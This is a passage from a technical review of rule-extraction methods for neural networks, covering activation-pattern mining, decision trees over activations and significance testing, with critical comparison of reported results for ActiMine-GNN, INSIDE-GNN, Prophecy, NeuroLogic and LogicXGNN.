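| 2,500 | 6,837 | 2.9 | 97.6% |
| 2,200 | 28,358 | 19.9 | 97.8% |
| 2,000 | 68,967 | 44.7 | 97.6% |

Lowering the threshold by a third multiplied the number of sets by 500 and the time by 700, but accuracy barely changed. With a minimum support of one row, mining had not finished after days.

Sorting the sets by class can take longer than finding them. In *Direct Discriminative Pattern Mining for Effective Classification*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2008) mined 844,258 frequent sets from the chess table in nine seconds, but took 884 seconds to look up which rows contained each set. ActiMine-GNN needs similar information to rank its sets, because a set's confidence depends on which graphs contain it.

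### What the threshold hides

A set that falls below the minimum support never reaches the ranking, however well it separates the classes. Suppose a network trained on BA-2Motifs, with its 500 ring graphs and 500 house graphs of 25 nodes each, has these two sets of units:

| Set | Where it is active | Share of nodes | Confidence for ring | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | One node in every ring graph, none in house graphs | 2% | 100% | 2.0 |
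| Y | Ten nodes in every graph | 40% | 50% | 1.0 |

Set X identifies the ring class perfectly. At a minimum support of 3%, the miner drops X and keeps Y, but the ranking then discards Y because its lift isn't above 1.

The decision tree can't always make up for the loss. Suppose X consists of units a and b, and each is active on many nodes of every graph, but they are active on the same node only in rings. Each unit passes the threshold on its own. But the tree uses only the number of nodes that activate each unit. If those numbers are the same in both classes, no combination of tests on them can show whether a and b are ever active on the same node.

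Cheng and colleagues (2007) give the best defence of a minimum-support threshold. They prove that a rare condition must have low information gain, which is the number of bits that a condition reveals about the class. When two classes are equally common, learning an input's class gives one bit. A condition that holds on 2% of the inputs, all from one class, gives at most about 0.02 bits, because it leaves the class of the other 98% almost as uncertain as before. A user can therefore decide how much information a set must carry and derive the minimum support from that.

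This argument assumes that each row has its own class. In ActiMine-GNN the rows are nodes, but the classes belong to graphs. Set X covers 2% of the nodes but half of the graphs, and it provides the full bit of information about the class. Counting support on graphs would fix this and prune just as safely.

A support threshold could realistically discard a discriminative rule. INSIDE-GNN's most discriminative house rule on this dataset holds in 490 graphs. If both floor corners of the house activate it, it is active on 980 nodes, or 3.9% of the total, so a threshold of 4% would discard it. Choosing the largest threshold that leaves 100 sets increases this risk. The risk also grows with graph size. In the DD proteins, which have 268 nodes on average, a set that is active on one node of every graph has a support of about 0.4%, below the lowest threshold that Raj and Mileo try.

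Lowering the threshold lengthens the search. Fang, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Mining Low-Support Discriminative Patterns from Dense and High-Dimensional Data*, explain that dense tables contain huge numbers of sets that are frequent in both classes, and a miner that ignores classes has to list them all. They propose scoring each set by its support in one class minus the highest support that any pair of its units has in the other. Adding a unit never raises this score, so a search can prune on it. The search then eliminates sets like Y early and has time for rarer ones, but it misses sets that contain a pair common in the other class.

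DDPMine, the algorithm Cheng and colleagues published in 2008, keeps FP-growth's tree but uses the classes during the search. It stores the highest information gain found so far. Before it builds a conditional tree, it calculates the highest gain that any set with that many rows could have, and skips the tree if this doesn't exceed the stored gain. In their example with eight rows, one item occurs in exactly the six rows of one class and has a gain of 0.811 bits. No set with six or fewer rows can have a higher gain, so the algorithm never builds that item's conditional tree. It then removes the rows that the best set covers and searches again. DDPMine uses branch and bound, as INSIDE-GNN does, on a compressed table. Cheng and colleagues report that it was orders of magnitude faster than mining first and selecting afterwards, with no loss of accuracy.

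### Results on three datasets

Raj and Mileo test ActiMine-GNN on BA-2Motifs, AIDS and BBBP, and obtain 8 to 15 rules per layer. For each rule, they keep only the nodes that activate its sets and count how often the predicted class stays the same. In layer 2, the class stayed the same for 94% of the covered graphs in BA-2Motifs, 91% in AIDS and 88% in BBBP, with 18%, 15% and 17% of the nodes kept.

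Layer 2 has the best figures on all three datasets, and Raj and Mileo use it for their comparison with other methods. The choice of layer matters little. On BA-2Motifs, layer 3 scores 89%, which puts it behind layer 2 by about five of the 100 test graphs.

Raj and Mileo's "fidelity" is this keep score, not the removal score of the INSIDE-GNN papers, so their 0.91 on AIDS can't be compared with INSIDE-GNN's 0.076. The nearest equivalent is one minus INSIDE-GNN's infidelity. The table shows the share of graphs that keep their class when only the mask remains. The INSIDE-GNN figures are for node masks and come from Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, while the GNNExplainer figures come from both papers.

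| Dataset | ActiMine-GNN | INSIDE-GNN | GNNExplainer, Raj and Mileo | GNNExplainer, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| AIDS | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| BBBP | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Even this comparison is unreliable. INSIDE-GNN's perfect score on BA-2Motifs comes from masks that cover almost the whole graph. GNNExplainer preserves the class of 49% of AIDS molecules in one paper and 99% in the other, although both papers report the same network accuracies to three decimals. By Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' figures, GNNExplainer would beat ActiMine-GNN on AIDS and BBBP, though with much larger masks.

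On AIDS, ActiMine-GNN keeps two or three atoms per molecule and preserves 91% of the predictions. This is also hard to reconcile with the INSIDE-GNN experiments, which suggest that the network assigns nearly any small fragment to the negative class. Coverage may explain the result, because Raj and Mileo score only graphs where the mask isn't empty. If their rules mostly cover negative molecules, almost any fragment would preserve the prediction. They report coverage only for BA-2Motifs, where it exceeds 95%, and don't test random masks of the same size.

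The mask sizes reported for the competing methods also look wrong. Raj and Mileo present them as the share of the graph each mask keeps, but eight of the nine match Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' sparsities truncated to two decimals, and those sparsities measure the share left out. If Raj and Mileo copied the figures, PGExplainer's masks on BA-2Motifs keep about 5% of the graph, not 95%, and ActiMine-GNN's masks are not the smallest on that dataset.

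### No test of necessity

Raj and Mileo also report an "infidelity" of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12, and conclude that removing the marked nodes greatly reduces the network's confidence, so the nodes are necessary. But they define infidelity as one minus fidelity, so it comes from the same test of keeping the marked nodes and doesn't measure the effect of removing them. If a molecule had two interchangeable harmful groups, a mask over one of them would get a low infidelity without being necessary.

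In one passage, Raj and Mileo write that deleting a single marked node from the ring flips the prediction in 94% of the graphs where the rule applies. The average keep score for the whole layer is also 94%, so the two figures may be the same measurement described in two ways. They also write that the method recovers the exact motif in every graph. But each motif has five nodes, which is 20% of the graph, so masks that average 18% can't contain the whole motif every time.

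### The missing running times

In the abstract, Raj and Mileo promise to report how much computation their method needs and how it scales, and to test how the results depend on the activation thresholds and the limit on the number of sets. But the paper contains no running times, no description of the hardware and no experiment that varies either setting. It also doesn't report how often the rules reproduce the network's output across a dataset. INSIDE-GNN's rules do so 89% to 98% of the time on the same three datasets.

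ActiMine-GNN is very probably faster than INSIDE-GNN, which took between three and 100 minutes on these datasets. ActiMine-GNN mines each layer once, while INSIDE-GNN mines it up to 20 times. A layer of 20 units also has at most 1,048,575 non-empty sets, not many more than the 844,258 that Cheng and colleagues mined in nine seconds. With so few sets, a network this small hardly needs a minimum support. A program could count every set in both classes without discarding any, but in a layer of 512 units it would need a minimum support or a search that takes the classes into account.

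## Decision trees over activations: Prophecy, NeuroLogic and LogicXGNN

A decision tree uses the output classes from its first split and never lists candidate conjunctions, so it can handle wide layers without a minimum support. ActiMine-GNN trains a tree on sets of units it has already mined. Prophecy, NeuroLogic and LogicXGNN skip the mining and train trees to predict the class from activations, or from conditions built from activations. They read each path from root to leaf as a conjunction. In this section, a path's support is the number of inputs that satisfy its conditions.

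### Growing a tree one unit at a time

The algorithm starts with all inputs in one group and looks for the unit that best separates the classes. A common measure is Gini impurity, one minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. For each unit, the algorithm splits the group into inputs where the unit is active and inputs where it isn't, then averages the impurity of the two parts, weighted by size. It chooses the unit with the lowest average and repeats the process in each part.

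The table used earlier to explain support and lift has eight inputs and four units. Inputs 1 to 4 are in class A, and inputs 5 to 8 are in class B. The average impurities are as follows.

| Unit | First test, all eight inputs | Second test, the seven inputs where h2 is active |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| h2 | 0.429 | – |
| h3 | 0.467 | 0.486 |
| h4 | 0.467 | 0.405 |

The tree tests h2, then h4, then h3, which gives five rules:

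- h2 inactive: class B (input 8)
- h2, h3 and h4 active: class A (inputs 1, 2 and 3)
- h2 and h4 active, h3 inactive: class B (input 7)
- h2 and h3 active, h4 inactive: class B (inputs 5 and 6)
- h2 active, h3 and h4 inactive: class A (input 4)

The second rule adds h2 to the discriminative pair h3 and h4 only because the tree tested h2 first. Most of the rules also require at least one unit to be inactive.

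To choose a test, the algorithm reads every unit's column once for the inputs in the group. The groups at one level of the tree don't overlap, so the time for a whole level is proportional to the number of units times the number of inputs. For ten levels, 512 units and 10,000 inputs, a computer has to read about 51 million cells, which takes well under a second. Doubling the width of the layer doubles this time but squares the number of possible conjunctions.

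But a tree over N inputs needs N − 1 levels if every test splits off a single input. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) therefore gives the running time of C5.0, a widely used tree algorithm, as proportional to N² times the number of units.

### Conjunctions that a tree misses

Suppose a network outputs class A when exactly one of two units, h1 and h2, is active, and all four combinations are equally common. The rule "h1 active and h2 inactive" then has a confidence of 100%, and a search over pairs of units would find it. But a decision tree splits on one unit at a time, and splitting on either h1 or h2 alone leaves the impurity at 0.5, the same as splitting on an irrelevant unit. Impurity therefore gives no basis for splitting on h1 or h2 first. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) ran the decision-tree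 learner C5.0 on 1,000 artificial inputs with ten features, where the class depended on two of them in this way. C5.0 produced a single rule, and its accuracy was 52.6%.

Trees also break up rules that overlap. Suppose the output is A when at least two of three units are active. Three short conjunctions describe this: "h1 and h2", "h1 and h3", and "h2 and h3". A tree sends each input down only one path. If it tests h1 and then h2, its rules for class A are "h1 and h2", "h1 and h3 but not h2", and "h2 and h3 but not h1". The rule "h2 and h3" never appears, and its replacement covers half as many combinations of active and inactive units.

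Third, the tree loses alternatives. If two units are active on the same inputs, then once the tree tests one, the other cannot split the inputs any further and never appears. A closed set would list both. Near-ties have a similar effect. If the tree in the example measured impurity by entropy instead of the Gini formula, h1 and h4 would tie for the second test. Choosing h1 would put input 3 in a rule of its own, "h2 active and h1 inactive", and leave only inputs 1 and 2 for the combination of h3 and h4. Both trees classify every input correctly, but a reader sees only one of them.

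### Prophecy: from an observed rule to a proved one

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method behind Prophecy. The method records which units in a layer are on or off, trains a decision tree on these records to predict the network's output, and keeps only the paths that had no exceptions in the data. It then uses a solver, a program for logical and arithmetic constraints, to check whether each of the paths with the highest support holds for every possible input.

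Their example network has two inputs, x1 and x2. The first hidden layer computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2). The second computes g1 = ReLU(0.5h1 − 0.2h2) and g2 = ReLU(−0.5h1 + 0.1h2). The score for class 1 is g1 − g2, and the score for class 2 is g2 − g1.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Class 1 scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
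| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

On these five inputs, testing h2 first gives the lowest Gini impurity and yields the rule "if h2 is off, the output is class 1". The rule is right on both inputs it covers, but it is false in general, because at (−1, 0) both units are off and the two scores tie at zero.

When a proof fails, Prophecy strengthens the rule by adding every unit in the layer that has the same state on all the supporting inputs. Here h1 is on for both supporting inputs, so the rule becomes "if h1 is on and h2 is off, the output is class 1". This version can be proved by a short calculation. When h2 is zero and h1 is positive, g1 equals 0.5h1 and g2 is zero, so class 1 has a positive score and class 2 a negative one. The rule therefore holds wherever x1 − x2 is positive and x1 + x2 is not, which is an infinite region, although the data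 included only two points from it. If the strengthened rule had also failed, Prophecy would have required every unit in the layer to match its state on one supporting input, and discarded the rule if that failed too.

In a larger network, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the condition but gets a different output. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function and the search is a linear programming problem, which can be solved quickly. But each unit that the condition doesn't fix could be on or off, so n such units give up to 2^n cases. Solvers rule out many cases early, but their running time is hard to predict.

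A proof matters most for inputs unlike the recorded ones. A rule that held on 100,000 inputs without exception can still fail on the next one, especially if someone designed that input to fool the network. A proved rule guarantees what the network will output, but that output may be wrong.

### Proofs for a collision-avoidance network

The main case study in 2019 was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Gopinath and colleagues examined one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units and outputs one of five instructions, such as "clear of conflict" and "strong left". With 384,221 inputs, learning the trees took an average of 45 seconds per layer. One rule for "clear of conflict" in the fifth layer held on 109,417 of the inputs (28%).

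The solver, Reluplex, proved this rule within five minutes, but only after two rounds of strengthening. In a later proof that used the same rule, the rule's condition fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units. The second round of strengthening can lower the rule's support on the data, though the first can't, so the figure of 109,417 describes the rule before strengthening.

They proved other rules that also fix the units in the earlier layers. Each of these rules describes a convex region of inputs (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), so it is easier to translate into ordinary ranges of distance, angle and speed. They proved 3,600 of these rules at about a minute each, which would take 60 hours if run one after another. Together the rules cover 5,532 recorded inputs, an average of 1.5 per rule. Fixing more units makes a rule easier to prove but brings it closer to describing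 a single example.

Some results were still informative. For one combination of distance and angles, the solver showed that the output is "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they hadn't known about.

Activation rules can also speed up proofs of requirements that engineers already have. To prove that every input in a region A leads to output B, it's enough to prove that every input in A satisfies some activation rule, and that the rule implies B. Each step involves only part of the network. For one requirement, the two steps took seven minutes, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. For another, the direct approach had failed to produce a proof after 12 hours. No single rule covered the region, so Gopinath and colleagues split it into pieces and checked them in parallel, in two batches. One batch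 finished in an hour, and the longest job in the other took 2 hours and 10 minutes. These are elapsed times for parallel jobs, so the total computing time was higher.

### What the newer tool proves

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into an automated tool with a newer solver, Marabou. Rules can now compare a unit's value with any numerical threshold. To prove a rule, the tool now finds the lowest and highest value of every input and every unit in the layer among the supporting training examples, then uses Marabou to try to prove the rule only within those ranges.

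These ranges enclose the supporting examples but can be much smaller than the region the rule describes, even though the paper calls them an over-approximation. In the two-input network above, the rule "if h2 is off, the output is class 1" has the supporting inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1). Between them h1 ranges from 1 to 2, so the output is always class 1 and the proof succeeds. The counterexample at (−1, 0) lies outside the ranges, so the tool would certify a rule that is false in general.

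If the first attempt fails, the tool fixes the layer's values to those of one example. If that fails too, it also fixes the input. This last attempt always succeeds because it only confirms the network's output on a single known input. A report that the tool proved a rule is therefore of little use unless it also states which attempt succeeded.

The paper gives two examples from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. A rule for the digit 5 covers 4,332 training images, and Marabou proved it on the first attempt in 15 seconds. The rule comes from a layer with ten units, one for each digit, which appears to be the output layer. It requires unit 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other unit except unit 9 to stay below 1,779. If these units are the scores for the ten digits, the rule adds little to the fact that the network answers 5 when 5 has the highest score.

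The other rule, for the digit 2, comes from a hidden layer with 32 units. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that the output can't be 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 within the ranges, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. On test images, the rule was right 95% of the time and covered 18% of the 2s.

### Trees on very wide layers

Prophecy's trees can handle far wider layers without the proof step. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues mined rules from a layer of 4,608 units in another digit-recognition network. When an image satisfied a sufficiently reliable rule, the program returned that rule's class and skipped the remaining layers. This cut running time by 22% but lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

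The 2025 paper mines rules from a much larger layer, in CLIP, with 263,168 activations per image. CLIP matches images to captions and processes the images with a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. Gopinath and colleagues used 497 pictures of cars and trucks, 97 of which CLIP had misclassified, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies an image correctly. Recording the activations took 262 seconds and finding the rules took 81 seconds. They conclude that the rules show potential.

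The test results don't support that conclusion. The published precision and recall figures imply 149 test images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. The rule for correct classification holds on 69 of those 100 images and on 34 of the 49 misclassified ones, or 69% of each group. Its lift is therefore 1.0, and it doesn't help predict whether CLIP classified an image correctly. The rule for mistakes holds on 11 test images, and CLIP misclassified four of them, or 36%, compared with 33% of all test images. Both rules had 100% precision on the training images.

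This is expected with 348 training images and 263,168 columns. As a tree grows, it splits the images into smaller groups. In a group of ten images, a random on/off column has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the classes exactly, so about 257 of 263,168 random columns would match. Fitting a tree to this many columns is now fast enough, but the tree needs far more images.

### NeuroLogic: choosing units before combining them

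Earlier methods aimed to express their rules in terms of the network's inputs, and translating the rules into that form took a lot of computation. DeepRED and REM-D start with rules over the last hidden layer and replace each condition with rules over the layer before. If a rule has three conditions and each has four replacements, it turns into 64 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid this in ECLAIRE by learning input rules for a whole conjunction at once, so the rule counts add instead of multiplying. With C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time is proportional to the number of layers, the width and the cube of the number of inputs.

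NeuroLogic works on one layer at a time and leaves the translation into inputs as a separate step. It builds on neural activation patterns, which are sets of units that are consistently active on inputs of the same class. To find them, it scores each unit and threshold t by

purity = share of the class with activation ≥ t + share of other inputs with activation < t

Purity is 1 for a useless threshold and 2 for a perfect one. Suppose a unit has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 on four inputs of the class, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on four others. A threshold of 0.7 scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, while counting every positive value as active scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. For a given class, purity ranks units in the same order as weighted relative accuracy, because one is a rescaled version of the other.

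For each class, NeuroLogic keeps the units with the highest purity (15 in the main experiment). Each input of the class then gives a row of 15 zeros and ones, and each distinct row becomes a conjunction. A decision tree compresses this long list.

Like a tree's first test, scoring units one at a time misses pairs that are informative only together, because each unit in the pair will have a purity near 1. But a well-trained network has usually combined such features before its last hidden layer, where Geng and colleagues applied NeuroLogic in their small experiments. On the artificial data where C5.0 failed, NeuroLogic's rules were right 89.6% of the time.

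The table shows how often each method's rules agreed with the network and how long the method took to run. CGXPlain is a successor to ECLAIRE, and C5.0 learned from the inputs without using hidden units. The two METABRIC datasets contain breast cancer records, and MAGIC contains telescope measurements.

| Dataset | NeuroLogic | ECLAIRE | CGXPlain | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 90.3%, 1.2 s | 91.4%, 6.2 s | 92.4%, 9.1 s | 53.0%, 0.1 s |
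| METABRIC, receptor status | 92.7%, 6.0 s | 94.7%, 124 s | 94.7%, 463 s | 89.3%, 20 s |
| METABRIC, tumour type | 92.0%, 2.3 s | 89.4%, 175 s | 89.1%, 285 s | 89.3%, 16 s |
| MAGIC | 90.8%, 17 s | 87.4%, 240 s | 91.5%, 45 s | 85.4%, 1.9 s |

NeuroLogic was 3 to 124 times faster than the two methods that use hidden units, with similar agreement. Its best result relative to the other methods was on tumour type, where its rules were right 90.7% of the time and the others did worse. But always predicting the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time, because only 8.7% of those patients have the rarer one.

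### Rules from a language model

The larger experiment uses DistilBERT, a text transformer with six layers and 66 million parameters, in a version that labels tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. NeuroLogic takes one vector per tweet from each layer, at the marker that opens the text. DistilBERT's vectors have 768 components, consistent with the paper's unit numbers, which go up to 757. Geng and colleagues give running times only for the small datasets. The DistilBERT experiment should not have taken long, since about 5,000 tweets and 768 units give fewer than four million numbers per layer, and finding the thresholds takes one sort per unit.

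| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Conjunctions, all four classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 |

The rules from layer 6 are as accurate as DistilBERT itself, which scores 80.59%, but they may not give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of tweets could disagree on up to 38.8% of them, and Geng and colleagues don't report agreement for this experiment. Layer 6 is also the easiest layer to extract accurate rules from, because DistilBERT computes its answer from the same vector. The lower accuracy in earlier layers shows how much processing remains before thresholds on single units can pick up the answer.

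Five units per class were often enough, and adding more sometimes reduced accuracy in the first two layers. Geng and colleagues attribute this to noisier units. Extra units may also add so little because some of the top units are near-copies of one another.

NeuroLogic states that existing rule-based methods fail to scale to transformers. That is plausible for methods that rewrite rules layer by layer, but it doesn't apply to a single tree trained on one layer, as Prophecy's run on CLIP shows. Reading 768 activations for each of 5,000 tweets at each of a tree's ten levels takes about 38 million steps. An ordinary tree could therefore be trained on all the units of layer 6, but NeuroLogic doesn't include this comparison, which would show whether choosing units by purity first improves the rules.

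To find out what the units respond to, NeuroLogic masks one word at a time and checks whether any unit in the rule crosses its threshold. For the top sadness rule, the words in layers 1 and 2 are mostly common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "is". By layer 6 they are words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Geng and colleagues used the resulting words to detect sad tweets and got an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. The word list still captures the rules only roughly, since the rules themselves match the network's accuracy.

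### LogicXGNN: neighbourhood shapes with thresholds

*LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for graph networks that appeared at ICLR 2026, addresses a similar gap between hidden rules and readable ones. It makes the shape of a node's surroundings part of every condition, so the rules include their own translation into readable terms.

LogicXGNN averages the last layer's node vectors over each graph and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the averages. The tree selects a few informative components and a threshold for each. Applying these thresholds to a single node's vector gives that node a short on/off pattern. LogicXGNN also computes a code for the shape of the node's neighbourhood, ignoring the labels, out to a radius equal to the number of layers. Each combination of shape and pattern that occurs in the training data becomes a predicate, which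 a graph satisfies if at least one of its nodes has that combination. A second tree predicts the network's output from the predicates.

The reused thresholds suit individual nodes only approximately. If a graph's average reaches a threshold, at least one of its nodes must reach it too, but a node can reach the threshold even when the average doesn't. In the paper's five-graph illustration, the threshold is 0.18, and the first graph has a node at 0.2 but an average of 0.125. The second tree has to handle such cases.

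The last step explains each predicate in terms of the input. When nodes have the same shape but different on/off patterns, another decision tree finds which labels distinguish them. In the illustration, nodes with a single neighbour are active if they are type B and inactive if they are type A. The final rule is that the output is class 1 if and only if some node has exactly two neighbours. A user can also see the real fragments that most often satisfy each predicate, which are valid by construction. INSIDE-GNN instead translates finished rules into subgraphs by searching for a shape that fits.

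### Agreement with the network, measured on real subgraphs

Geng and colleagues argue that rival methods measure agreement with the network on something other than what the user sees. GraphTrail, for instance, writes logical formulas over hidden concepts and draws a subgraph for each concept. The user sees only the subgraphs, but the published agreement is for the concepts. According to their introduction, GraphTrail reports 66% agreement on Mutagenicity (called Mutagen in the INSIDE-GNN papers), yet none of its explanation subgraphs for that dataset is chemically valid.

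Their own results contradict that example. In the appendix, GraphTrail's agreement on Mutagenicity is 73.9% in concept space and 65.9% on real subgraphs, so the 66% seems to be the agreement on real subgraphs. Another table lists 61.9% of its subgraphs for that dataset as valid. The blood-brain barrier dataset, BBBP, is a better example. GraphTrail reaches 97.2% agreement there in concept space, but none of its subgraphs is valid, and its agreement falls to 50% when the rules have to match real molecules.

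The cause is partly a programming error in GraphTrail, whose code attaches atom labels to the wrong positions when it draws a subgraph. A comment in the code marks the assumption behind this step as incorrect. The example shows that measuring agreement in concept space can't reveal such a fault, but it doesn't show that concept-based rules must have it.

The replacement measure, data-grounded fidelity, matches each rule's subgraphs against the input graph and checks whether exactly one class's rule holds and whether that class is the network's output. It weights the graphs so that all classes count equally. With two classes, a method that assigns every graph to the same class scores 50%. GraphTrail gets this score on BBBP because its invalid subgraphs never match anything, so every molecule ends up in the same class.

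| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 82.7%, 20 s | 79.8%, 2,540 s | 31.1%, 310 s |
| BBBP | 85.3%, 140 s | 50.0%, 5,650 s | no rules, 360 s |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4%, 610 s | 65.9%, 20,050 s | 39.0%, 730 s |
| NCI1 | 73.8%, 440 s | 60.0%, 24,070 s | 9.6%, 880 s |
| IMDB | 74.2%, 20 s | 35.4%, 1,070 s | 0.0%, 330 s |

LogicXGNN's claimed average gain of over 20% is a gain of 21 percentage points over GraphTrail. Its claim to be 10 to 100 times faster also fits GraphTrail, which is 33 to 127 times slower. GLGExplainer, which groups single-graph explanations into concepts, is only 1.2 to 17 times slower.

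The measure favours trees because it counts an answer as wrong if no rule holds or if rules for both classes hold, and a tree always gives exactly one answer. This is why GLGExplainer scores 0% on IMDB, which is worse than guessing. A default class would have raised its score. A graph can also satisfy a LogicXGNN predicate through general label rules, while the other methods require an exact match with a particular subgraph.

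The LogicXGNN experiments didn't include INSIDE-GNN, although it also produces rules for whole classes. INSIDE-GNN's exhaustive search took 43 times as long as LogicXGNN on BBBP and 69 times as long on Mutagen, though on different networks and machines. The two methods' agreement figures aren't comparable, because the INSIDE-GNN experiments used counts of hidden patterns and didn't weight the classes.

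LogicXGNN also finished on three social-network datasets where both competing methods exceeded the 12-hour limit. On 203,088 graphs of Reddit discussions, it reached 87.4% in just over an hour. On Twitch it reached 59.7%, not far above the 50% that a constant answer would get. The three Twitch runs listed in the appendix average 56.8%.

### How readable the trees are

The rules for BAMultiShapes are an example of overlapping conjunctions from a decision tree. According to Geng and colleagues, a graph in this artificial dataset belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three motifs: a house, a wheel and a grid. They write that LogicXGNN recovers this rule, with "p52 and p55" as the conjunction for house and wheel and "p280 and p113" for wheel and grid.

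In the full list of rules, each of these pairs comes with three further predicates that must be absent. The second pair has a more serious problem, because the list also contains the same rule with p113 absent, and that rule predicts class 1 too. Since the tree gives the same answer with or without p113, this path is weak evidence that it has learned the combination of wheel and grid. The published trees for Mutagenicity and BBBP also contain splits whose two branches predict the same class. Tree algorithms often make a last split like this because it leaves one branch purer, even though the majority class is the same in both. Pruning would remove such splits.

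The predicates on BAMultiShapes are numbered up to at least 4,495, while the training set has 800 graphs, so the tree chooses from more columns than it has examples, as with CLIP. But the rules agree with the network on 82.7% of new graphs after weighting, well above the 50% for a constant answer, so they capture some of its behaviour.

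## Is a mined rule real, and does the network use it?

Prophecy's rules for CLIP were right on every training image they covered but of little use on new images, because a search over so many columns finds some that fit by luck. A search over a million conjunctions carries the same risk. A rule that doesn't just fit by luck may still contain units that have no effect on the output, or units that each respond to several unrelated things.

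### Luck in a large search

Even if the hidden units had no connection with the output, a statistical test at the usual 5% level could accept about 52,000 of the 1,048,576 conjunctions over 20 units. Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga (2009), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery*, treat every frequent set as a separate hypothesis and control the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting even one false finding in a search.

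The simplest control is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A rule's p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a match at least as good. With 2^20 conjunctions, it must be no higher than 0.05 / 2^20, or about 4.8 × 10^-8. Suppose the network assigns 500 of BA2's 1,000 graphs to each class. If a rule for the house class holds on x graphs, all of them in that class, its p-value under Fisher's exact test is

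C(500, x) / C(1000, x)

which is slightly less than 1/2^x for any x above 1. Five graphs are enough without a correction, but the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 24.

*Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) warns that Bonferroni misses many real patterns when the number of candidates is huge. The remedy comes from the statistician Tarone, who noticed that some hypotheses need not be counted. A set of units that holds on 14 graphs can't have a p-value below 5.6 × 10^-5, even if all 14 are in the same class. If the threshold is lower than that, the set can never pass, so it can't become a false finding. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) defines the corrected threshold as the largest value σ for which

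σ × (number of sets whose p-value could be as low as σ) ≤ 0.05

If only 1,000 of the million conjunctions hold on 15 or more graphs, the threshold is 0.05 / 1,000, or 5 × 10^-5. This is about 1,000 times the Bonferroni threshold, with the same guarantee.

This also makes the search feasible, because any set that contains a too-rare set is itself too rare, so a frequent-set miner such as FP-growth can skip it. Tarone's argument therefore gives a principled minimum support, whereas ActiMine-GNN chooses its minimum based on how many sets remain.

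A third option is to mine one half of the graphs and test only the resulting rules on the other half. INSIDE-GNN found 20 rules on BA2, so the threshold would be 0.05 / 20.

| Correction | Highest p-value allowed | Fewest graphs, all in the rule's class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 5 |
| Bonferroni, all conjunctions | 4.8 × 10^-8 | 24 |
| Tarone, in the example above | 5 × 10^-5 | 15 |
| 20 rules tested on a held-out half | 0.0025 | 9 in that half, so about 18 in all |

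Splitting the data needs more graphs than Tarone's method here, because it uses half of the data to find the rules. But it gives an unbiased estimate of each rule's confidence. Without the split, the estimate is too high for rules that the search picked because they scored well.

None of these corrections accounts for overlap between the conjunctions. If two conjunctions hold on nearly the same graphs, testing both adds little to the risk of a false positive. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) accounts for the overlap by shuffling the class labels. In the basic version, the program shuffles the labels many times, finds the smallest p-value each time, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these p-values fall below. The same procedure would work for INSIDE-GNN's contrastive score, which has no p-value. But at the speed of INSIDE-GNN's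 exhaustive search, 1,000 shuffles would take two and a half hours on BA2 and 52 days on DD.

Some associations are not due to chance but are still uninteresting. A large protein has more nodes that might activate a conjunction, so if large proteins mostly fall in one class, many conjunctions will be associated with that class. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* introduces FastCMH, which tests patterns within groups that share another property while also applying Tarone's idea. Grouping the proteins by size would show which rules reflect more than size.

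### What the systems check

ActiMine-GNN is the only graph system with a named correction for multiple testing. Raj and Mileo say it uses Holm's method, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. But they don't name the test that produces the p-values or report any adjusted results. The correction would also be too weak if m were the 100 sets that remain after ranking, instead of all the sets the miner ranked.

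Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used test graphs to measure how well a decision tree over INSIDE-GNN's rules matches the network. The search for rules probably included those test graphs, because the best rule for the house class holds on 474 house graphs, while an 80% training split would contain only about 400. The LogicXGNN and NeuroLogic experiments use separate test data. ExplaiNN has a different safeguard, since a chance association rarely saves more bits than it takes to state the rule.

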